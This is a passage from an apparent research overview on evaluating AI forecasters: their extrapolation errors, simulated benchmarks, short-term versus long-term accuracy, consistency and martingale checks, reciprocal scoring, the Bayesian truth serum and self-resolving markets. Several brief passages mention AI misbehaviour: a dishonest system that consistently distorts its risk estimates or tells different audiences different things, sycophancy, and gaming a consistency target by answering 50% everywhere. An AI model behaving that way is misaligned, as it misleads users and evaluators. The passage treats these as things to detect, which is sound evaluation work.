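|---|---|
| FreeCiv, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
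| FreeCiv, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics that an intervention ends | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a similar sudden drop | +0.61 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices from the end of 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices during 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles, two weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

In the control series, which grew in a straight line before a sudden drop, stronger models did better, so the drop alone doesn't cause the problem. The problem occurs when growth accelerates and then breaks. Stronger models detect the acceleration better and extend it further. Their 90th percentiles rise with the trend while their 10th percentiles stay about where they were.

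When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, it wrote that the hyperinflation could end with a currency reform. It then extrapolated the trend anyway, giving percentiles around seven million times higher than the eventual outcome.

Yes/no questions can hide errors like this. Suppose a disease causes 1,000 cases a week now and will cause 300 a few months later. Forecaster A puts the 90th percentile for that later week at 2,000, and forecaster B puts it at 200,000. Both might give a 20% chance of more than 1,000 cases, which would earn each a Brier score of 0.04. But the usual penalty for a 90th percentile that turns out too high is a tenth of the excess, which is 170 for A and 19,970 for B. In FreeCiv, stronger models did better on yes/no questions (a correlation of +0.45) but worse on the CRPS at the longest horizon. To check that the type of question wasn't responsible,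 Merrill and colleagues calculated Brier scores from the same percentiles, and the correlation with capability again changed sign.

The choice of data weakens some of these results. Merrill and colleagues picked the Covid-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth trends had broken, and a forecaster who expects growth to continue will do badly on such a sample. The measles data are better evidence because they include all 1,339 usable state seasons from 1928 through 1962, whether or not the epidemic was severe.

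Most of the tests also didn't tell the models what the numbers measured. Telling them the country and that the numbers were Covid-19 cases turned the correlation positive (+0.39). Telling them only that the data concerned a communicable disease nearly removed the measles effect at 20 weeks, which went from −0.50 to −0.08 among the models in that comparison. Naming the subject made no difference for the hyperinflations, although the models could usually identify the crisis when Merrill and colleagues asked directly. Someone who asks an AI system about an epidemic will normally say so, which makes the measles result less alarming in practice than it looks in the table.

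### Too high or too low?

Lee and colleagues returned to the measles data in November and described a fault that seems to be the opposite. If a forecast is calibrated, the outcome should exceed its 75th percentile about 25% of the time. At 20 weeks, measles cases exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82.3% of the time, averaged over 28 models. In FreeCiv, the figure was 55.8% at the longest horizon. By this measure, the models' upper percentiles were usually too low.

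Both findings can be true because one measures how often a model errs, while the other also takes into account the size of each error. A model can be too low in most seasons and still receive most of its penalty for being far too high in a few. Suppose ten seasons each end with 500 cases, and a model's 75th percentile is 300 in eight of them and 20,000 in the other two. The outcome exceeds the 75th percentile 80% of the time. But the penalty is three quarters of the shortfall when the 75th percentile is too low and a quarter of the excess when it is too high, so the eight low forecasts receive penalties totaling 1,200 and the two high ones receive penalties totaling 9,750.

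This is only a possible reconciliation, and it fits poorly with the measles results as *Is Capability a Liability?* explains them. The paper attributes stronger models' lost points mainly to 90th percentiles that are too high in routine seasons. But if cases exceed the 75th percentile more than four times in five, the typical model can hardly be overestimating routinely. Reporting how often and by how much each model overestimated would clear this up.

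The newer FreeCiv results also differ from the older ones. In November, more capable models made better forecasts of quantities at every horizon, with an overall correlation of +0.59. This time the models were newer, the questions covered more subjects, and Lee and colleagues scored forecasts against 1,000 replays instead of one continuation. They also divided each score by the typical spread of outcomes for that kind of question, which keeps questions with big numbers from dominating the average. The upper-tail problem is real enough to test for, but stronger models don't seem to be worse at forecasting extremes as a general rule.

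The newer forecasts were still poor. No model predicted FreeCiv's quantities as well as a simple rule that took the current value and added the average change in the other games.

### How far simulated worlds stand in for the real one

If simulated worlds are a good substitute for real questions, models that forecast well in them should also forecast well on real questions. Lee and colleagues found that their ranking of models had a correlation of 0.90 with FutureEval's, 0.86 with that of Prophet Arena (another live test), and only 0.37 with ForecastBench's. Most of the agreement may reflect that more capable models do better on both kinds of question. After an adjustment for general capability, the correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, all too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

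Even if models ranked almost the same on games as on real events, that wouldn't show that their errors are the same size in both. A model that overestimates disasters tenfold in Micropolis may have learned roughly how often real cities flood, but not how often the game's programmers made them flood. A model could also forecast the games better than real events, because the games' code is public and probably in its training data.

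Simulations allow some tests that real-world benchmarks can't. Lee and colleagues could rerun a simulated epidemic with and without a vaccination campaign and score forecasts of both. They could also reveal one true fact about a FreeCiv game, such as that a civilization had lost three cities, and see how models revised their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction about nine times in ten, but they misjudged by how much, so on average their forecasts didn't improve. Alexander thinks the difference in difficulty between ordinary and conditional forecasts might be similar in games and in reality. This assumes less than expecting the forecasts themselves to be equally good in both.

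The epidemic simulator also provides a check on the missing-information problem. A textbook epidemic formula that used only the figures in the report beat 17 of the 24 models at forecasting infections without a vaccine, so the report contained enough information for those models to make better forecasts.

An artificial earthquake catalog can show whether a forecasting method would work if faults behaved as the simulation assumes. Similarly, a simulated city can test whether a model reasons well about rare events that follow fixed rules. But it can't include kinds of disaster that its programmers never thought of, and those may matter most for questions about 2050.

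Evaluators can test whether the errors on small probabilities also occur on real questions by collecting events that a model gives about a 1% chance and counting how many happen. Telling a true frequency of 3% from 1% would take about 230 independent questions on average, as with systems A and B. A live test could gather that many short-range questions within a year or so if the organizers didn't supply the market price.

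## Does accuracy on short-term questions vouch for long-term forecasts?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. Anyone who therefore trusts such a system's forecasts about 2050 assumes that accuracy over months makes a forecaster credible over decades. People make the same assumption about human experts, because few experts have a long-range record to examine. Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, explains why old forecasts rarely provide such a record. Many were too imprecise to score, and others depend on figures that may no longer be public or reliable.

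### What has to stay the same

Accuracy on short-term questions is evidence of accuracy on long-term ones only if the same skills matter at both horizons. Much of the skill in forecasting next week is finding the latest news, which helps less with forecasts for 2050. The skills that matter can change even over short periods. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models with market prices at various times before questions resolved. Some models beat the market at longer lead times, but the market overtook them as the outcome approached because it reacted faster to breaking news.

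The process behind the events also has to be stable. If a country has a 1% chance of civil war each year, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. A forecaster who has learned the 1% from recent years can calculate the 22%, but that estimate will be wrong if the country's politics change.

The incentives for short-term and long-term forecasts also have to be similar. Forecasters who will see their errors next month have a reason to be careful that they lack when forecasting for 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, consider forecasting tournaments a poor fit for questions about human survival, because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. An AI system can have the same problem, as the story of Requiem illustrates.

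### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 partly to find out whether short-term accuracy is linked to long-term forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some of them about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

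By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

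Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
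| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes aren't independent, because rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them. If they were independent, together they would favor the experts by about 65 to one. If they count as a single event, they favor the experts by only between two to one and four to one.

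On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts predicted faster technical progress in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate. This may partly explain why the two groups tied overall.

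The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their views on long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero.

### What a correlation of zero leaves open

Forecasting skill could still carry over to long-term questions despite this result. Nobody knows the right answers for 2100, so the institute could compare short-term accuracy only with the long-term forecasts themselves, not with their accuracy. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 5%. Two forecasters with good short-term records say 4% and 6%, and two with poor records say 1% and 9%. The first two are closer to the truth, so their skill has carried over. But each pair averages 5%, so the correlation between short-term accuracy and the stated risk is zero.

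The test could also have missed a real correlation. With 169 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. Suppose the true correlation between skill and some view of long-run risk is 0.3, and luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in measured accuracy. The expected measured correlation is then 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, so the study would miss the relationship about half the time.

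Luck probably accounted for much of the variation, because there were only 38 questions, several with a common cause, and the most and least accurate groups differed by just 0.18 standard deviations. The public sample was 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Including people with such different levels of skill would make a relationship easier to detect.

Short-term questions also can't settle a long-term disagreement unless the two sides answer them differently. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-term forecasts but not short-term ones. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. But someone could reasonably think that AI will become dangerous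 only once it is much more capable. On either explanation, the short-term questions provide little evidence about who is right.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030, and a few do divide the participants. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favor the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

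### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Some 25-year forecasts have already been scored. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) covers forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both times, participants estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test explosion. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. Participants counted as specialists if they had worked on the topic.

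The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better). The "base rate" forecaster has an unfair advantage because its forecasts use the rate at which the events would turn out to happen.

| Topic | Years ahead | No change | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
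| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores on both topics were higher, and therefore worse, at 25 years than at five, partly because more of the events had happened by then. The base-rate forecaster's score rose by 0.08 on each topic, while the specialists' score rose by 0.03 on nuclear weapons and 0.09 on borders. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' score was still half the base-rate forecaster's. The border specialists' score was about an eighth lower than the base-rate forecaster's, compared with about a third lower at five years.

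The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to the others. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

These successes come from just three countries. Tetlock and colleagues measured the specialists' advantage on 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon, but Pakistan's tests alone decided five of them. The combinations are far from independent, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests. Tetlock and colleagues also chose topics that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. They acknowledge that skeptics can attribute the results to easy questions in a calm period.

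The study supports the idea that knowledge of a subject can help forecasters over 25 years. It is weaker evidence on the value of track records, because Tetlock and colleagues identified specialists by their work rather than by their past accuracy. They did find that accuracy declined more slowly on the topic where specialists had an early lead, but two topics are too few to establish a pattern.

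Their questions about nuclear war show how a good record can mislead. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. But 25 years without nuclear war was only 1.09 times as probable under their forecast as under the other. If a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse. Tetlock and colleagues warn that top forecasters will score worse than other people whenever a risk they dismissed more readily comes true. They also suggest that the habits that make forecasters accurate in ordinary years may leave them more exposed to sudden change.

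### Why distant questions can look easier

Forecasting websites have much more data, though over shorter periods. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the blogger niplav, analyzed about 45,000 forecasts from each of two sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, with horizons from one day to ten years. The correlation between horizon and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. Taken at face value, these figures mean forecasting years ahead is about as easy as forecasting days ahead.

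Comparing average scores across horizons is misleading because people ask different kinds of questions at different horizons. Suppose forecasters score 0.20 on hard questions and 0.02 on easy ones a month ahead, and 0.25 and 0.05 five years ahead, where lower is better. They do worse at the longer horizon on both kinds. But if 80% of the one-month questions are hard and only 20% of the five-year ones are, the average score improves from 0.164 to 0.09, an example of *Simpson's paradox*.

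When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, those made closer to the outcome were generally more accurate on both sites. This comparison removes differences between questions, but it mostly measures how much forecasters learn from news while a question is open. niplav's estimates of the horizon at which forecasts become no better than chance ranged from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, depending on the method, so the data evidently can't determine that horizon.

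A better test is to ask the same question on the same day for several future dates, as ForecastBench does with its dataset questions. But when *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used 200 of these questions to test a language-model forecaster, only the answers for 7, 30 and 90 days ahead were available.

Simulations and historical data extend the comparison for language models somewhat. In the strategy game FreeCiv, Lee and colleagues found that models' forecasts got worse as the horizon grew. Merrill and colleagues found a more troubling pattern in the measles data, where the ranking of models changed as well. The more capable models had lost their two-week advantage by eight weeks, and from 12 weeks on they tended to do worse than the less capable ones. Someone who chose a model for its two-week forecasts could therefore have ended up with one of the worst at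 20 weeks.

Merrill and colleagues didn't find this reversal for influenza, where cases overshoot less. For measles, telling the models that the numbers described a disease weakened the reversal, though much less at 12 weeks than at 20. But if a ranking can sometimes reverse within a few months, we can't assume it will hold for decades.

### How much a short-term record is worth

How far a good short-term record should raise our trust in long-term forecasts depends on how much of the record was luck and how strongly short-term and long-term skill are correlated. Suppose a forecaster's short-term record is two standard deviations above average, better than about 98% of others, and luck accounts for half the variation in such records. If the correlation between the two skills is 0.9, the best estimate of the forecaster's long-term skill is 0.9 × √0.5 × 2, or about 1.3 standard deviations above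 average, better than about 90% of forecasters. If the correlation is 0.3, the estimate falls to 0.4 standard deviations, better than about 66%. We can't tell from the studies above which correlation is closer to the truth.

A short-term record is most informative when the long-term question covers the same kind of event as the questions already scored, over a longer period. If an AI system's one-year probabilities of civil war are calibrated across many countries and several years, that is reasonable evidence that its three-year probabilities are too, and weaker evidence for its 25-year ones. It is hardly any evidence for the system's forecast of how AI will change warfare by 2050, because no one-year question tests that.

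A bad short-term record seems more informative than a good one. If a system gives events a 10% chance of happening within a month and 30% of them happen, there is little reason to expect it to be better calibrated on long-term questions, where it has had no feedback.

Even a strong correlation between short-term and long-term accuracy would only help us choose among forecasters, not show that the best of them is accurate enough to rely on. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists who had studied borders for years made 25-year forecasts that were only slightly better than the base rate.

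## What can be checked before the outcome arrives?

Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 yet, and a good record on questions about next month is weak evidence that such a forecast is accurate. But evaluators can already test whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, since inconsistent probabilities can't all be right, whatever the outcome. They can also compare the forecast with those of other skilled people or systems.

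### A profit whatever happens

Suppose an AI system gives a 60% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more will strike Southern California by 2044. In a separate session, it gives a 50% chance that none will. A trader who could bet at these odds would sell two tickets, one for 60 cents that pays $1 if the earthquake happens and one for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader would collect $1.10 now and pay out $1 in either case, for a profit of 10 cents.

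A *consistency check* tests whether a forecaster's probabilities obey the rules of probability, and it can be done before the outcome is known. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of bets against a forecaster's probabilities can guarantee a profit if, and only if, those probabilities break the rules, as Andrews and Sarkar explain in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026). Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

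Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, imagine an automated market that starts from the forecaster's probabilities and pays by the log score. A trader who moves the price of an event from F to p gains ln(p/F) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − F)) if it doesn't. The trader picks the new prices that make the worst possible result as good as possible. If the forecaster gives an event probability F and its opposite probability G, the trader's guaranteed profit is:

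−2 ln(√(F(1 − G)) + √((1 − F)G))

The trader's guaranteed profit is zero when F and G add up to 1. If F is 60% and G is 50%, the trader moves the prices to about 55% and 45% and gains 0.010 whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check.

The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. A system that gives an event 1% and its opposite 89% is also 10 points off, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057. Even so, the threshold is lenient for rare events. If a system gave an earthquake 1% and its opposite 97%, its two answers would imply earthquake probabilities of 1% and 3%, the same as system A's and system B's forecasts. The profit would be only 0.005, so an evaluator who cares about rare events needs a lower threshold.

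Paleka and colleagues use ten such rules. For example, two wordings of the same question should get the same probability. The chance of a war, multiplied by the chance of a ceasefire if there is a war, should equal the chance of both.

### Do consistent forecasters score better?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions that resolved between May and August 2024. They built about 500 sets of related questions for each consistency rule, then compared each forecaster's average inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

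| Compared with the Brier score | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Overall, inconsistency tracked accuracy a little better than exam errors did. A second measure of inconsistency, based on standard deviations instead of profits, did even better (correlations of 0.85 and 0.66). But the comparison included only about a dozen forecasters, several of them versions of the same model. With 12 forecasters, a correlation below about 0.58 could easily be chance. The 0.92 correlation is also the highest of ten results, so it probably exaggerates how well that rule would work on new models.

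Those questions resolved within months, so results on them can't establish that consistency correlates with accuracy on forecasts made years ahead. To help test this, Paleka and colleagues published a benchmark of 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Anyone can measure a model's consistency on it now. In 2028, researchers can check whether the more consistent models were also more accurate, provided someone has saved forecasts from enough models.

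Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o-mini more consistent by replacing its probabilities with the ones the imaginary trader would have chosen. The new forecasts obeyed the rule in question better, but they didn't reliably obey other rules better or get better Brier scores. The change does guarantee that the total log score over the related questions improves by at least the trader's profit, but that profit is usually tiny. In the earthquake example it is 0.010 over two questions, while a forecaster who said 50% to both would lose 1.39.

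Consistency is a risky training goal because a model that answers 50% to every question perfectly passes the tests on opposites and rewordings. Paleka and colleagues expect that a model would struggle to satisfy many different rules at once without a consistent picture of the world, but that picture could still be wrong.

### Stock returns in 2035

Andrews and Sarkar test all the implications of a set of forecasts at once. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and divided the next day's return into four ranges. Each model gave a probability for each of the 14 events that can be built from those ranges, in a separate session for each event. A computer searched for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked.

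In one case, the model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, a total of 78.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%. A trader could make a guaranteed profit of 1.1 cents at those prices by betting on each of the two ranges and against the combined one, with each bet paying a third of a dollar.

The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2, while the models' Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91), although some models' training data may have included the test dates. It also took far less data to tell models apart by consistency than by Brier score. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in consistency and only 32 in Brier score.

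Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years later, which put the last group of questions in 2035. The average profits were 0.80, 0.70 and 0.77 cents, compared with 0.21 cents for the next day. The inconsistency was about four times as high at two years, but it didn't grow after that. The wording may have caused the increase, since the long-range question was more complicated and included an instruction to assume that the company would survive. Small changes in wording matter a lot in this test, and even adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent.

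These results show that evaluators can run the check at a ten-year horizon. They give very little evidence of long-range skill, because a forecaster can predict one day's return in 2035 about as well as possible by using the base rates.

When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one session, almost all of the inconsistency disappeared. Evaluators who want to know what answers separate users would get should ask the questions in separate sessions.

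### Revisions that nobody can predict

A forecaster's probabilities should also be consistent with the ones it expects to give later. Suppose a system gives a treaty a 30% chance of being signed by 2040 but expects to raise this to 40% next month. It already has a reason to say 40%, so it is either misreporting its estimate or not using what it knows. An honest forecaster that handles evidence properly can expect its forecast to change, but not to rise or fall on average. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. For example, if next month's news is equally likely to raise the forecast to 50% or lower it to 10%, today's forecast should be 30%.

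Evaluators can test for it long before 2040. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a straight line to many questions:

revision = constant + M × first forecast

If revisions are unpredictable, M should be close to zero. If M is 0.1, a forecast that starts at 80% will on average rise six points more than one that starts at 20%.

He and colleagues compared the opinions that models expressed at the beginning and end of their reasoning on forecasting questions, debates from Reddit and decisions on academic papers. A separate model rated how confident each opinion was. Their measure, M, was usually positive, meaning that the models moved further toward whatever they had favored at the start. Where the answers were known, a higher M went with worse Brier scores. A positive M doesn't show whether the first opinion was too cautious or the last too confident. Evaluators could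 run the same test on forecasts about 2050 that a system issues every month.

This test also lacks data when events are rare. If a country has a 1% chance of civil war each year, the correct forecast of war within 25 years is 22.2%. After one peaceful year, with 24 left, it falls to 21.4%. So the right revision is a small drop in 99 cases out of 100 and a jump to 100% in the other, which exactly balances the drops. An evaluator who follows 20 such countries for two years has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no war. All the revisions will then be downward, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the forecasts started too high.

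### Perfectly consistent and wrong

Systems A and B can both pass every consistency check even though their forecasts can't both be right. A gives a 1% chance of an earthquake next year, a 99% chance of none, and a 22% chance of at least one in the next 25 years. B gives 3%, 97% and 53%. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. Someone who never revises their forecasts also passes the martingale test.

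If a set of probabilities fails a consistency check, at least one of them must be wrong. Passing is only weak evidence that any of them is right, and it doesn't prove that the forecaster is honest. A dishonest system could secretly halve its estimate of every annual risk and still be perfectly consistent, as long as it did all its calculations from the halved figures.

Consistency checks are better at catching dishonesty that depends on the audience. If a system tells a company's supporters that a new regulation is unlikely and tells the company's opponents that it is likely, evaluators can discover this by posing as each kind of user and asking the same question.

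### Predicting another team's forecast

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the missing outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recommend recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and earns more the closer they come. If you expect the other team to research the question well and to have no particular bias, your best guess of their answer is your best guess of the truth. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this method.

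Karger and colleagues illustrate the main difficulty with an example in which three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Agreement on any of these answers is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone, so the prize by itself gives them no reason to prefer the careful answer.

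But suppose Anna always does the serious modeling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does. If they also expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, the only remaining equilibrium is 500 million. The method therefore depends on some forecasters caring about the truth for its own sake, and on the others knowing that they do.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using private information. If you alone have read an important article in a language that few people know, you should ignore it when predicting the other team's forecast. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, since teammates may read the same languages and use the same search engines.

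### Two tests on people

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one randomly chosen group that the five people closest to the actual outcomes would win $100 each. A second group competed to be closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters who answered the same questions, and a third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. Each person gave five percentiles for each quantity.

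The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. More negative numbers are better.

| Group | People | Error of the 50th percentile | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

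Reciprocal scoring improved the 50th percentiles about as much as scoring against outcomes did (p = 0.40 for the difference). It did somewhat worse on all five percentiles taken together (p = 0.03), but that measure is questionable because it adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, so a forecaster does best by giving the same number five times. The group scored against outcomes may have done better on it just by giving narrower ranges.

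The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people as well as ordinary scoring does. But the forecasts were for less than four weeks ahead, a range at which careful people can usually find the same relevant information. They may disagree about what is relevant to a forecast decades ahead.

In the other study, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters in the summer of 2020. Over two weeks, the teams estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies and each of two combinations of them. Nobody can observe the deaths under a policy that the government didn't adopt, so these conditional forecasts can't be scored in the ordinary way. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected the combination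 of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000.

The forecasts of deaths without any new policy could be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The teams' agreement about policies did not indicate that their forecasts of deaths would be too low.

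Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports sometimes differed from their beliefs, by an average of 15%. Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to report something other than what they believe whenever they think their peers are mistaken.

### Answers that are surprisingly common

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to make an honest answer pay even for someone who expects to be in the minority. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each one. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the score for choosing answer k as:

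ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who chose k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) term raises the score when k is more common than people predicted. In the sum over all answers, yⱼ is the respondent's own prediction for answer j, and α is a positive weight. The sum rewards accurate predictions and is zero for a perfect one.

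Suppose 40% of respondents say that a certain country will have a civil war by 2050, and everyone had predicted that 25% would say so. Before the reward for predictions is added, a "yes" earns ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and a "no" earns ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, even though most respondents said "no".

Honest answers score better because people can treat their own opinion as evidence about how common it is. Someone who expects a war will therefore usually predict that more people will answer "yes" than someone who doesn't, and will expect "yes" to be more common than the group as a whole predicts.

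The proof assumes a very large group in which everyone tries to maximize their expected score. They must start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, though the organizer doesn't need to know those beliefs. Each person's opinion must be an independent draw from the actual distribution, and people with different opinions must have different expectations about what others think. No answer can be ruled out in advance. Under these assumptions, honest answers are an equilibrium, so nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest, but the group's honest opinion may still be wrong.

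Mytsyk and colleagues used this score to train a language model against *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They sampled a group of responses to the same true/false question, treated each response as a respondent, and trained the model toward the higher-scoring responses without using the correct answers. Training reduced the share of answers the model changed under pressure from a user from 23% to 4%. Its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%, about as much as when they trained it on the correct answers.

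This is encouraging for honesty, since the model evidently had better answers than the ones it gave under pressure. But the theory may not explain the success, because a related method that doesn't ask for predictions also worked, while two others with similar guarantees of honesty didn't. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that giving higher rewards for rarer answers made the difference. The experiment also didn't test forecasting, since the questions were about known facts.

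### A market settled by its last forecast

The Bayesian truth serum collects opinions separately, without combining them into one forecast. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that does both. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If the final probability is r, someone who moved the forecast from p to q receives:

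r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For example, someone who raises the forecast from 20% to 30% earns 0.08 if the market ends at 40% and loses about 0.05 if it ends at 15%. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and so should know the most. But paying people for agreeing with a later forecaster isn't enough to make them honest, because they could try to influence that person. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by requiring at least k forecasters between anyone paid by the formula and the end of the market. If those k people bring enough information of their own, it outweighs any attempt to mislead them.

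The proof that honesty is an equilibrium uses five assumptions:

- The forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, and everyone knows this.
- They all start from the same beliefs about the outcome and about what information people might receive.
- Different pieces of information lead to different probabilities, so people can work out from a forecast what its maker knew.
- Once the outcome is fixed, each person's information is independent of everyone else's.
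- Everyone's information is at least slightly useful, and nobody's is close to decisive.

Their formula shows roughly how many people this takes. Suppose each forecaster has a clue that points to the correct answer 70% of the time. Then k must be at least 45 to guarantee that the final forecast a forecaster expects is within one percentage point of that forecaster's honest probability. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, k must be at least 149.

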